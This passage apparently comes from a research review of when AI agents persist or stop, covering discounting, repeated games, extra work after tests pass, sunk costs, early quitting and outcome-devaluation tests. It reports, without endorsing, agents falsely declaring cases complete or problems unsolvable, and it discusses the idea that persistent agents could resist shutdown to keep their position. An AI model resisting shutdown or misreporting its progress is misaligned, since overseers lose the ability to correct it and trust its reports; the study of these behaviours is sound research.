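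Even if an annual rate did carry over to an agent's own work, we could infer little from it about a short project. Suppose the agent of the base example discounts at 5% a year. If each unit of time in the example is a year, the agent stops after 6.99 years. If the unit is a month, its rate is only 0.0042 per month and it stops after 11.8 months. If the unit is a day, it stops after 18.6 days, while the principal, with her rate of 0.1 per day, would stop after 3.58 days.

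A principal with a discount rate of 0.1 per day probably expects the result to lose value quickly, because a competitor may publish first or a decision is due. An agent that applied a financial discount rate instead would miss this and work far too long, even without any unusual desire to continue. The principal should tell the agent why delay matters.

Small differences between models' rates also have large effects on short projects. The highest rate in *EconEvals* is three times the lowest. When both rates are much smaller than λ, tripling the rate shortens the work by (ln 3)/λ. In the base example this is 2.20, as large as the whole continuation bias.

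### Repeated games with an uncertain end

Researchers can use games to study how agents treat the future without asking about money. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) uses a version in which the players score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. Defecting always scores higher than cooperating in a single round, but in a repeated game the other player can punish it later.

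If the game continues after each round with probability δ, a player who wants the highest total should multiply the next round's points by δ, just as if it were discounting. A 10% chance that the game ends after each round corresponds to an r of about 0.105 per round, almost the same as in the base example.

The simplest opponent to analyse cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates with it expects 3/(1 − δ) points, and one who always defects expects 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. A far-sighted player should therefore cooperate with this opponent when the chance of the game ending after each round is 10% or 25%, and defect when it is 75%.

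Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments at all three levels, with language models playing against ten well-known fixed strategies and one another. The prompt stated the chance of ending and told the models to maximise their total score. The two more advanced models cooperated at these rates:

| Chance of ending each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
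| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as the calculation predicts. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini as doing the opposite, because it cooperated more when further rounds were least likely, but the rise has a simpler explanation. With a 75% chance of ending after each round, matches last 1.33 rounds on average, so three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, compared with about a tenth at a 10% chance. A player that usually opens by cooperating and defects mainly after the other player has defected would therefore cooperate more in short matches without changing its strategy. GPT-4o mini also died out after two of the five phases of that tournament, so its 96% cooperation rate comes from fewer matches. The safest conclusion is that expected match length had little effect on its strategy.

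Match length alone can't explain Gemini's response, because Gemini must have changed its opening moves. Still, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with small models, and Gemini didn't always reason well about the future. In one match, it gave a 25% chance of the match ending as a reason to maximise points in the short term. Cooperation would have earned more against its opponent, a forgiving strategy, although Gemini had no way to be sure of that.

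In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) took an experiment previously run with people and repeated it with six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. People cooperated in 9% of rounds when the chance of another round was zero, 27% when it was 50% and 38% when it was 75%. The models averaged 33%, 38% and 38% in the same three conditions.

Some models hardly responded at all, which is not visible in the averages. Claude 3.5 cooperated at least 98% of the time at every level, and DeepSeek-R1 less than 2%. Even a very patient player should defect if it expects the other player to, so DeepSeek-R1's low rate doesn't show that it is impatient.

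For some of these models, the prompt's wording affected cooperation more than the horizon did. Claude 3.5 cooperated 100% of the time when the prompt described a zero chance of continuing, but 37.5% of the time when it described a single round, even though the two games are the same. Zheng and colleagues suggest that merely mentioning the future led models to cooperate. An agent like this would respond to talk of a long relationship rather than to its likely length.

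Some researchers put a discount factor into the game itself. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had agents take turns as donor and recipient, with a new partner each time. Giving costs the donor c and brings the recipient b, which is more than c. A donor becomes a recipient in the next round, so if donors help only those with a good reputation, giving costs c now and brings b one round later. It pays when

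γb ≥ c,

where γ is the discount factor that the researchers chose. The agents learned one another's reputations through public gossip. Reasoning models mostly cooperated when a good reputation would pay and held back when it wouldn't, while chat models often gave when they had nothing to gain. Without gossip, giving never pays, yet GPT-4o mini still gave 36% of the time.

This shows that some models can act on a discount factor, but they may not have one of their own. The researchers gave the models γ and the aim of serving their own interest, and a model that follows instructions well would use whatever number it was given. The same is true of the chance of ending in the other two experiments. A very impatient model might defect even when the stated horizon favoured cooperation, so Gemini's cooperation at a 25% chance of ending suggests that it wasn't adding much discounting of its own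 per round.

The theory in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives each agent a private discount factor but doesn't assume that the agent finds the best action. Instead, the agent samples a guess about the other player's strategy from its beliefs and responds to that guess. The theory predicts that an agent that forecasts only the other player's next move can settle into an equilibrium of the single-round game, but generally can't sustain cooperation that depends on later rounds. An agent that compares whole plans can sustain that cooperation.

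Kang tested this by running one network, Qwen 3.5-27B, with different decision procedures in five repeated games, and the results matched the predictions. The model looked short-sighted or far-sighted depending on whether the procedure had it predict one move or evaluate a plan. A developer may therefore change an agent's apparent patience by changing how it plans, without further training.

### Whether memory makes an agent patient

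Su argues that an agent's discount factor comes from the software that runs it, not from the trained network. On this view, an agent has reason to value future payoffs if it keeps its memory, account and record of past work, but not if it starts afresh each time.

The argument rests on a theorem about an agent that works for the same principal period after period. In each period the agent can try hard or coast, and it earns a bonus if a check confirms that it succeeded. Let u_H be its expected gain in a period when it tries hard, after subtracting the cost of the effort, and u_L its expected gain when it coasts. The interesting case is u_L > u_H, where the agent gains more in the current period by coasting. The principal threatens to stop all bonuses permanently after a confirmed failure.

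If the agent counts next period's payoff at δ of its face value, trying hard in every period is worth u_H/(1 − δ). Su compares this with coasting once, gaining u_L and receiving nothing afterwards. Trying hard is at least as good when

δ ≥ (u_L − u_H)/u_L.

For example, suppose the bonus is 1 and the check never misses a failure. Working hard succeeds 80% of the time and subtracts 0.5 from the agent's payoff, while coasting succeeds 50% of the time and subtracts 0.1. Then u_H is 0.3 and u_L is 0.4, and the agent works hard if δ is at least 0.25.

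But the proof treats coasting as if the principal always punished it, although the model says that she can't see effort. She sees only whether the agent succeeded. A coasting agent gets away with it half the time in this example, and a hard-working one loses its bonuses a fifth of the time through bad luck. Allowing for both, and keeping the assumption of a perfect check, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (u_L − u_H) / [(p_H − p_L)u_H + p_H(u_L − u_H)],

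where p_H and p_L are the chances of success with and without hard work. The threshold in the example rises from 0.25 to 0.59. If hard work cost 0.7 instead of 0.5, Su's formula would give 0.75, but by the corrected one no discount factor below 1 would be high enough. Persistence can still support effort, but it takes more patience than the theorem implies, and sometimes no amount is enough.

A larger difficulty is that δ multiplies the chance that the agent will still be there to collect a later reward by how much the agent cares about that reward. Memory and a lasting account can raise the chance, but they may not affect how much the agent cares. Suppose a better memory system raises the chance of continuing from 50% to 95%, but the agent counts later rewards at only a fifth of their value. Its δ rises from 0.10 to 0.19, which is still far below either threshold in the first example.

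Su claims only that an agent whose behaviour depends on its memory and record acts as if it discounts, not that agents have feelings about their future. The simulations can't test this claim because Su set δ by hand, at 0 for the two simplest contracts, 0.2 for the next and 0.5 for the full system. Removing the agent's stake in staying on changed the return on resources by only 0.1%. Su explains that the bonus alone made effort worthwhile in this simulation, so the threshold for δ was zero.

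The simulated agents' effort also faded more slowly under the richer contracts, which Su presents as consistent with the theorem. But this result mostly reproduces Su's simulator settings, which include a rate of decay for each contract. Under the simplest contract, effort halved after 41.5 tasks, and the decay setting of 60 tasks implies a half-life of 41.6.

Another simulation varied both the agent's stake in the future and the strength of the checks. The theorem implies that the stake should matter most when checks are weak, but the stake raised effort by 2.2% with weak checks and by 4.8% with stronger ones. Su reports this as a case outside the range where the theorem applies, and says the most important test still to run is one with weak checks and a smaller bonus. The experiment with real language models compared wording and resources on separate tasks, so it didn't test whether an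 agent works harder because it expects to continue.

If persistence does make agents patient, it may also lead them to resist being shut down. Su notes that anything that makes staying in operation valuable to an agent also makes shutdown a loss to it, and that a capable agent could learn to protect its position. The principal in the base example would then have given her agent a new reason to keep the project going, and the agent might want to work past 3.58 to keep its job.

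A researcher could test the claim directly by promising a larger future computing budget to two copies of the same model, one that keeps its memory between tasks and one that doesn't. If only the copy that keeps its memory worked harder, and the researcher could rule out that it was imitating a human employee, the result would be the first real support for Su's claim.

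## How long agents keep working, and when they stop

In the base example, the agent works until 5.78, although the principal would have stopped at 3.58. To find such a gap in a real agent, a researcher has to know when it should have stopped. Researchers can come closest to knowing this in coding tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks, an agent gets a report of a real bug in a Python project and submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). Hidden tests then check whether the patch works. If researchers save every version of the patch, they can run the hidden tests on each one and see when the agent first had a working fix.

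The agent in Guo's research project sees its successes, and each one is a reason to continue because a good project will produce more. But a coding agent needs only one success and can't see it, so it has to judge from its own tests whether it has finished.

### Work after the tests pass

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, studied about 6,000 runs by eight open-weight models. They replayed each run's commands without calling the model again, saved the patch after every command, scored each patch with the hidden tests and added up the cost so far. They ran their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, in two scaffolds (the software that carries out a model's commands), the minimal mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate SWE-agent.

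In mini-SWE-agent, the model's patch passed the project's own tests at some point in 60% of runs. After the first pass, the model issued 18 more commands, mostly to run more tests, write new test scripts and clean up. These commands made up 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80% to 87% of those runs, the model submitted the patch that had first passed. In SWE-agent, the same model issued 44 to 51 more commands after the first pass, which made up 66% of the cost, and it submitted the patch that had first passed in 55% to 58% of runs. How long an agent keeps working therefore depends on its scaffold as well as its model.

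Two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, incurred about 40% of their cost after the first passing check. Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.7-Flash and the Gemma 4 models had a passing check in at most 6% of runs. This doesn't mean that they stopped promptly, because some of them checked their patches with their own scripts, and the researchers' main measure didn't count those checks.

*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measures how long agents keep working after their first patch that passes the hidden tests. In successful runs of the two models studied most, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after that patch. Commercial models showed the same pattern. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a working patch by step 9 and continued for 10 more steps, while GPT-6 Luna continued for 6.

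This measure makes the extra work look worse than it is. Once a patch passes the hidden tests, later changes can only lower its score or leave it the same. Cim and colleagues found that 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a working patch later broke it and submitted a faulty one. But the agents couldn't see the hidden test results, so it was reasonable for them to keep checking. It would be fairer to start counting from a test result that the agent has seen.

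### When more work pays

Even a test result the agent has seen is unreliable. When Qwen3.6-27B's own tests passed, the hidden tests still failed about 30% of the time, so there was often something left to fix. Yang and colleagues worked out when continuing helps by considering a rule that stops a run once the tests have passed twice on the same patch. Compared with letting the agent finish, the rule changes the share of tasks solved by

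ΔQ = −r × u × δ.

Here r is the share of runs that the rule stops, and u is the share of those runs in which the agent would later have changed its patch. The net repair, δ, is the share of these changes that turn a failing patch into a working one minus the share that do the reverse.

For Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, r was 0.88, u was 0.40 and δ was 0.08, so the rule lowered the share of tasks solved by 2.8 percentage points. In mini-SWE-agent, δ was nearly the same, at 0.07, but the model changed its patch in only 10% of the stopped runs, and the loss was 0.3 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was −0.18, meaning the model's later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping it early raised the share of tasks solved by 0.9 points.

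Whether the extra work is a mistake also depends on what a solved task is worth. In SWE-agent, the rule saved 54.2% of the cost but lowered the share of tasks solved by 2.8 percentage points. The work it cut was worth doing if a solved task was worth more than 0.542/0.028, or about 19 times the cost of a run. Somebody who would otherwise pay an engineer to fix the bug would probably want the agent to continue, while somebody running thousands of low-value tasks might not. In the researchers' own calculations for SWE-agent, the best time to stop moved from the first passing test to the fourth or fifth as the value of a solved task rose, and Guo's η has the same effect.

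Some principals would have wanted the work done after the first pass, so the 66% of cost that came after it does not by itself show a continuation bias. The evidence for a bias is stronger in mini-SWE-agent. On 178 of the tasks there, waiting for each further pass changed the share solved by at most 0.1 points. But on another 115 tasks, stopping at the first pass lowered the share solved by 3 points.

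Guo's question of when to abandon a project that has produced nothing corresponds more closely to the runs that never succeed. About 30% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs in mini-SWE-agent never produced a working patch. With perfect hindsight, stopping successful runs as soon as the patch worked would have saved 39% of the total cost, and abandoning hopeless runs at once would have saved another 36%, for 75% in all. No agent could save this much without knowing the outcome in advance, but the split shows that failing to give up can waste about as much as failing to notice success.

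### Getting an agent to stop

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent when to stop. The standard prompt in mini-SWE-agent asks the model to test edge cases before it finishes. When Yang and colleagues replaced this with an instruction to submit as soon as the relevant tests passed, the cost fell by only 8.4% and runs became about one step shorter.

After the model's first passing test, they also asked whether it would submit now. It said yes in 6% to 7% of 439 cases. Otherwise, it mostly ignored the question and went on to its next check. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued, the patch already worked.

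A fresh copy of the same model, shown only the bug report, the patch and the test result, did somewhat better. Stopping when it approved the patch saved 14.0% of the cost, compared with 20.8% for the two-pass rule on the same runs. But it still returned 160 of the 272 working patches for more work. This copy had done none of the earlier work, so attachment to past effort can't explain why it returned them.

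Fine-tuning was more effective. The researchers took the model's own runs, cut each one at the point where the tests had passed twice on the same patch, and trained the model to submit there. To keep the rest of its behaviour the same, they also trained it to make the same next move it had actually made at earlier points in those runs. The training data had 215 examples of stopping and 896 of continuing. Across six repetitions of the training, the cost on 256 other tasks fell by an average of 30.0%, and the share solved fell by 1.2 percentage points.

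By the earlier arithmetic, that is a good tradeoff unless a solved task is worth more than 25 times the cost of a run. The loss is uncertain, though. The six results ranged from 3.1 points worse to 1.2 points better, and the researchers couldn't rule out an average loss of more than 2 points, the limit they had set in advance.

In comparison experiments, training on the same runs without the stopping examples raised the cost by 9.0%. Placing the stopping examples at random earlier points made the model give up almost at once, and it solved only 2.2% of tasks. When the examples came at typical stopping times but didn't follow a passing test, the share of tasks it solved was 14.6 percentage points lower. Stopping sooner evidently helped only if the model had learned which evidence to stop on.

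### Sunk costs

In Guo's model, past work matters only through the agent's belief, so a long stretch without a success brings the agent closer to quitting. People often do the opposite and continue because of sunk costs, which are money or effort they can no longer recover. A language model could have picked this up from human writing, and it would then have a continuation bias unrelated to the value of success.

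In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic test from management research. Playing a financial executive, the model invested $10 million in one of two company divisions, learned how that division had performed, and then divided another $20 million between the two. In the original experiment, people were most likely to keep funding a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. The model gave a failing division $4.65 million if it had chosen that division itself and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. A successful division got about $14 million in both cases.

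The bias appeared when the researchers changed the social setting. Two models that discussed the decision as equals escalated their commitment in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other advised. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years. It gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

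The executive's loyalty is weak evidence about sunk costs. The prompt tied the character's stock options to the failing division and added a divorce and a child's college fees, so the character had a financial reason to support the division regardless of how much had already been spent on it. The result for the two equals is stronger evidence, but it comes from one model playing one investment game, and two models that defer to each other may settle on whatever one of them suggests first.

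Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B. The model decided whether to continue failing projects under twelve conditions, which varied its persona, whether the prompt named the experiment, and whether the story came from a textbook or was new. Mentioning an earlier investment never changed the rate of continuing by more than 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people. However, the stories said that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so the model didn't have to work out the prospects itself, as an agent on a real project would.

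*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) came closer to that situation. Its agents searched small collections of fictional documents to answer questions such as which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. Before an agent began, the researchers filled its history with ten steps along a false trail. In the Norwick example, the trail led through the event's organising committee to the wrong organisation. Comparison runs began with an equally long history of irrelevant documents. The agent then had 12 tool calls to find a more productive line of search.

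Eight of the nine models switched to a productive line less often after the false trail. For seven of them, the rate fell by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and they still switched in most trials. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, went from switching in 87% of trials to 23.5%. Describing the earlier work as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference, whereas people are more prone to escalate their commitment when they made the first decision themselves. The models probably switched less often because the text in their context kept pointing to the same leads, not because they had invested in them.

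*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) provides clearer evidence of persistence that lowers performance. It adapted a game designed to study sunk costs, in which players try to fill nets and can abandon one goal for another. GPT-5 abandoned goals less readily than people did and filled fewer nets as a result, although once it switched, it chose the best alternative as efficiently as they did. Each model played only 40 games, and the models may have seen data from the original experiment in training because those data were public.

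These results conflict less than they seem to. Models mostly ignore past investment when the prompt sets out the prospects clearly, and they persist more when they have to judge the prospects themselves from a long history. Delegated work usually resembles the second case.

### Weighing the cost of finding out more

Guo's agent continues only while it expects to gain more than it loses from another moment of work. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether models make this kind of comparison. In its simplest puzzle, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box, which multiplies any prize it later wins by γ, or commit to one. It should commit as soon as the probability it assigns to the prize being in some box is higher than γ.

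Suppose the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. If γ is 0.5, committing to the first box wins 0.6 on average, while checking it first wins 0.45. If γ is 0.8, each check reduces the payoff less and the best plan wins about 0.74, so the agent should check.

Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94% of puzzles when the prompt stated the probabilities and the model could reason before acting. Without reasoning, it did so in 20%. When it could reason but didn't know the probabilities, it did so in 23%, though no agent could reliably find the best policy without them. A small model can therefore judge whether more information is worth gathering if it is told the probabilities and can reason first.

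The model did less well when it had to learn this from experience. In another task, it had to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could test the format first or run its code and see what happened. Ding and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward that shrank with every test and every run of the code, and the relative size of these two penalties varied. Training raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the trained model always tested first, even when testing carried the larger penalty. Although the reward favored taking the penalties into account, the model had learned a fixed routine that did well on average. When the researchers also supplied estimates of the likely format, the model learned to adapt to the penalties and earned an average reward of 0.268.

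*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar decision in simulated medical interviews, where a model must decide after each answer whether it knows enough to make a diagnosis. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, rarely chose to stop, however much it had learned. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good stopping decisions, it stopped more often as the conversation got longer, apparently regardless of what the patient had said.

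The researchers then trained the model on pairs of conversations that differed only in the last question and answer. In each pair, the right decision was to stop after the answer that greatly improved the chance of a correct diagnosis, and to continue after the one that left the chance below 30%. Conversation length could no longer predict the right decision, and the model learned to stop when it received the decisive information. These patterns come from three example conversations, but the method also improved diagnoses across the test sets.

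A principal can also take the decision away from the agent. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, built a separate program that decides, before the work starts, how many tools an agent should have. The program goes down a ranked list of tools and stops when it estimates, without using the agent's judgment of costs, that adding any more would not be worth the extra cost. In a simulated retail service, it gave the agent an average of 4.4 tools instead of 7, and the agent succeeded about as often.

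### Stopping too early

Agents also abandon work they should have continued. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that pursue cases for patients, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. Only 219 runs reached the limit on actions. Nearly all the agents that stopped early had done some of the work, and they failed mainly because they didn't find the route to a solution. Many reported that the case was complete. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished will stop early no matter how much it values success.

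Longer tasks can make early stopping worse. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate fell from 78.6% in the smallest workload band to 8.1% in the largest, and the median share of its allowance left unused when it failed rose from 18.1% to 96.1%. In one document-processing job, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 11 of 81 pages and stopped after 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. The scaffold again made a difference, as the same model got substantially different results on a subset of the tasks when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding software.

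*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports an extreme case from a research project much like the one in the base example. The model, qwen3.7-max, wrote a hypothesis and a way to test it, said it was ready for the next instruction, and stopped after about 65 seconds without running an experiment. It may have been acting like a chatbot, which is supposed to answer and then wait for the user's next message.

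Other benchmarks show the opposite pattern. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), agents were still working when the 90-minute limit expired in 79% of the unresolved runs. Whether agents quit early or run out of time depends partly on the limit, because a tight one ends a run before the agent has had much chance to give up. To find out when agents would stop by themselves, researchers have to give them more time than they need.

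The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, also limits how long an agent can work. Quitting as it fills up can be sensible, as long as the agent doesn't misjudge how much room the work needs. By the formula for an undiscounted episode, the agent in the base example should continue until its belief falls to 5.3% if it has ten units of time left, but should quit at 18.2% if it has only one.

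*Lost in Context* (2026) reports this mistake, which it calls context anxiety, in models that declare problems unsolvable when they could in principle have solved them. These models overestimated the tokens needed by about 24%, while models that attempted the problems without signs of context anxiety underestimated them by 19%. The paper suggests that overestimating leads models to give up, but a model that is already about to give up might instead produce a high estimate to justify stopping.

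*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) uses the same name for a milder behaviour, in which a model compacts its context (replaces earlier text with something shorter) long before it has to. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi first compacted at a median of 29% of the budget, and Claude Opus at 16%. Telling Kimi to consider compacting only at 85% raised its median to about 84%. Early compaction was much easier to correct with a prompt than Qwen3.6-27B's extra checking.

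*Back to Basics* (2026) shows that training can make an agent stop too early or too late. The researchers trained a web-browsing agent on short episodes that each covered one or two basic skills and ended with a "done" step. Its median run on the full tasks of the WebArena-Lite benchmark then fell from 40 actions to 8. When they trained the agent on the same steps without the final "done", it ran to its 40-action limit in 96% of cases. It solved about a fifth of the tasks either way, 20.3% with the "done" steps and 22.5% without them. When the agent stopped depended heavily on whether its training episodes ended with "done", as one would expect if stopping was a habit.

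## How to tell a habit of continuing from a preference for it

We can always describe an agent's behaviour as the pursuit of some preference. If we assign a payoff of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else, the agent maximises its payoff. So asking whether an agent continues from habit or from preference is meaningless until we restrict the payoffs it could have.

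Suppose an agent works for 5.78 units of time whatever its prior. Guo's formula fits this behaviour if η is 27 when the prior is 0.1, 3 when it is 0.5, and 1/3 when it is 0.9. The fit is exact, but it can't predict what the agent will do at a new prior, because each prior needs its own η. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, make the same point about theories of compulsive behaviour, which fit any result if read loosely enough.

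Two restrictions solve this. The payoffs must depend on what the project produces, not on the work itself, or a taste for exactly 5.78 units of work would count as a preference. They must also stay the same from case to case, so that payoffs fitted to some choices predict others. For example, if the fitted η is 3 when the agent's prior is 0.5, the agent should stop at 1.39 when its prior is 0.1. If it works until 5.78 in both cases, the preference account is wrong.

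Measuring persistence alone can't show whether an agent continues from habit or from preference. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) considers counting how many measurements an agent takes before it submits its estimate of a height, when each new measurement adds less than the last. But the paper notes that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count could come from habit or from deliberate effort.

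### One stopping time, many agents

We have already seen that a single stopping time can't separate keenness from impatience. Rearranging Guo's formula shows why:

τ = (1/λ) [ ln(θ/(1 − θ)) + ln η + ln(1 + λ/r) ].

The benefit-cost ratio η and the discount rate r affect the stopping time only through the product η(1 + λ/r), which is 18 for the agent in the base example. With η = 3 and r = 0.1, the product is 3 × 6. With η = 9 and r = 0.5, it is 9 × 2, so a much keener and much less patient agent also stops at 5.78. The two agents stop at the same time whatever the prior, because changing the prior odds adds the same amount to both stopping times.

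They separate when λ changes. Since η = (λh − s)/s, a researcher who slows the successes down also has to make each one worth more, or η will change as well. With η held fixed in this way and a prior of 0.5, the two agents stop at these times:

| Success rate λ | η = 3, r = 0.1 | η = 9, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.30 |
| 0.5 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| 0.25 | 9.41 | 10.41 |
| 0.1 | 17.92 | 23.80 |

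Slow projects distinguish the agents best, because the patient agent continues largely for what it may learn, and it learns little per unit of time from a slow project. The short trial spell described earlier would also distinguish them, with indifference points of 1/4 and 1/10.

### The slope test

The same formula gives a test that doesn't require knowing η or r. If the agent follows the model, its stopping time rises by 1/λ for each unit increase in log prior odds or in ln η. In the base example that slope is 2. Raising the prior from 0.25 to 0.75 multiplies the odds by nine, which should add 2 ln 9, or 4.39 units of time. Doubling η should add 1.39. Any agent that fits the model has these slopes, whatever its η and r, while an agent with a pure continuation habit has a slope of zero for both.

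The slope on the odds isn't enough by itself to tell a habit from a preference. Training could teach an agent to stop whenever its belief falls to about 5%, just as fine-tuning taught a coding model to submit after its tests had passed twice. The agent would then be following the evidence out of habit, with a slope of exactly 2 on the odds but zero on value.

A slope between 0 and 2 is also ambiguous. The agent might be partly habitual, or it might plan properly but treat a stated probability of 90% as if it were 70%. An agent that believed successes came at half their true rate would have slopes of 4. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns more generally that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goals. Its remedy is to test the agent's abilities first, then change the task's layout without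 changing its difficulty. Here, a researcher could copy the running agent at several points and ask each copy how likely the project is to be good. If the answers are wrong but the agent stops where they imply it should, it is misjudging probabilities rather than continuing out of habit.

### Devaluation in rats and people

Psychologists have a more drastic version of the value test, called outcome devaluation. They train an action that earns a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the action persists.

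Adams and Dickinson developed the test with rats that pressed a lever for food, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) recount in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. After training, researchers either feed a rat its fill of the food or pair the food with a drug that causes nausea. They then return the lever but withhold the food, because a rat that received food it no longer wanted after each press would soon learn to stop, whatever had made it press before. To press less from the start, the rat has to know that the lever produces that food and take into account that it no longer wants the food.

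After the reward is devalued, moderately trained rats press the lever less, but extensively trained rats often keep pressing, which psychologists call a habit. In a 1982 experiment by Adams, the moderate group had made 100 rewarded presses and the extensive group 500. The effect depends on more than repetition, because rats that could choose between two levers with different rewards remained sensitive to devaluation even after long training. An agent that repeatedly chooses between a project and safe work may be closer to those rats than to rats with a single lever.

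The usual explanation comes from reinforcement learning. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, distinguish model-based methods, which use an internal model of the world to work out where actions lead, from model-free ones, which store results of past experience. A simple model-free learner keeps a number Q for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every step:

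Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where R is the reward, s′ is the next situation and α is the speed of learning. If the food loses its value in another cage, the number stored for the lever doesn't change, so the rat keeps pressing. A model-based rat foresees the food and stays away.

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects to explaining habits as model-free learning, because such learning is driven entirely by the value of rewards, whereas a habit is supposed to be independent of them. Habits may instead be sequences of actions that run as a unit once triggered. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* finds evidence that people use both model-free learning and action sequences. This debate matters less for an AI agent, because a stored value that no longer changes and a fixed sequence would both count as continuation habits, since neither responds to what continuing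 is now worth.

A third possibility is that the agent uses a successor representation, which Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023) describe in *Navigation through the complex world*. Such a learner stores predictions of the situations it will reach and looks up their value separately, so it adapts at once when a reward loses its value but slowly when actions begin to lead somewhere else. A researcher who only devalued the reward would mistake it for a planner. The paper lists three standard tests, which change the value of the reward, its probability, or the consequences of the actions. The two slopes cover value and probability, so a thorough experiment on an AI agent also needs to change the consequences of its actions.

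### Why people are hard to test

Researchers have found it surprisingly difficult to produce habits in people by repetition. Tricomi and colleagues succeeded in a 2009 study. After three days of pressing keys for snacks, participants kept pressing for a snack they had eaten their fill of, while those with one day of training pressed less. De Wit and colleagues then failed in five experiments, two of which used the same task. In another, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks by pressing foot pedals, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. The students with more practice were no more likely than the others to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

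Some people in such experiments keep responding, but Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that many of them still want the reward. A participant who has eaten enough crisps may be collecting more for later, or pressing out of boredom. The researchers therefore used money and devalued one of two rewards by turning it into a loss. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted their behaviour. The other 36 adjusted less and, on average, rated the devalued reward as more attractive, so some had probably misunderstood the change. The group with more training had fewer of these students (12 of 52, against 24 of 55), whereas habits should become more common with training.

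The other standard test reverses the link between action and reward, so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test doesn't detect the effect of training either. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* suggests that people may need weeks or months of repetition to form a habit.

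That explanation doesn't settle what would happen with language models, which can go through far more repetitions than a student in a laboratory. But the criticism by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues applies fully to these models. Before calling an agent's persistence a habit, a researcher has to check that this agent has registered, in this run, that success is now worthless.

### A proposal for AI agents

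In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber proposed running a devaluation experiment on AI agents. Their interest is in psychiatry, where researchers disagree about whether compulsive behaviour comes from strong habits or from weak control by goals. They would train two identical copies of an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues, one briefly and the other at length. They would then make a reward worthless, either by telling both copies that it no longer has value or by setting it to zero in a separate phase, and test both without feedback.

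If the agent has strong habits, only the copy with long training should keep responding, and it should still know which response earns which reward. If goals only weakly control the agent's behavior, both copies should keep responding, and both should know this poorly. The difference also matters to a principal, because a reminder may stop an agent that has lost track of what its work achieves but wouldn't stop one with a strong habit.

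Schulz and Scheuber worry that a language model could produce the expected pattern because it has read about habits. To check for this, they propose testing a "told copy", which is the same model without the training but with a description of the training in its prompt. If the told copy also persists, the result could have come from the description alone. The researcher first has to show that the copy can use such descriptions, since a small model may ignore them. None of the 43 studies they reviewed, which mostly apply psychiatric terms to machines, included this check.

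They still consider behaviour weak evidence, because a network can solve a simple task in many ways. To settle the question, they would silence the network's pathway from the cue to the response and see whether the agent becomes sensitive to value again. This is possible only if that pathway is separate from the rest of the network, which nobody has shown for a habit of continuing.

Schulz and Scheuber describe a design for the experiment but report no results. There appears to be no published outcome-devaluation experiment on a language-model agent.

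### An experiment on a research agent

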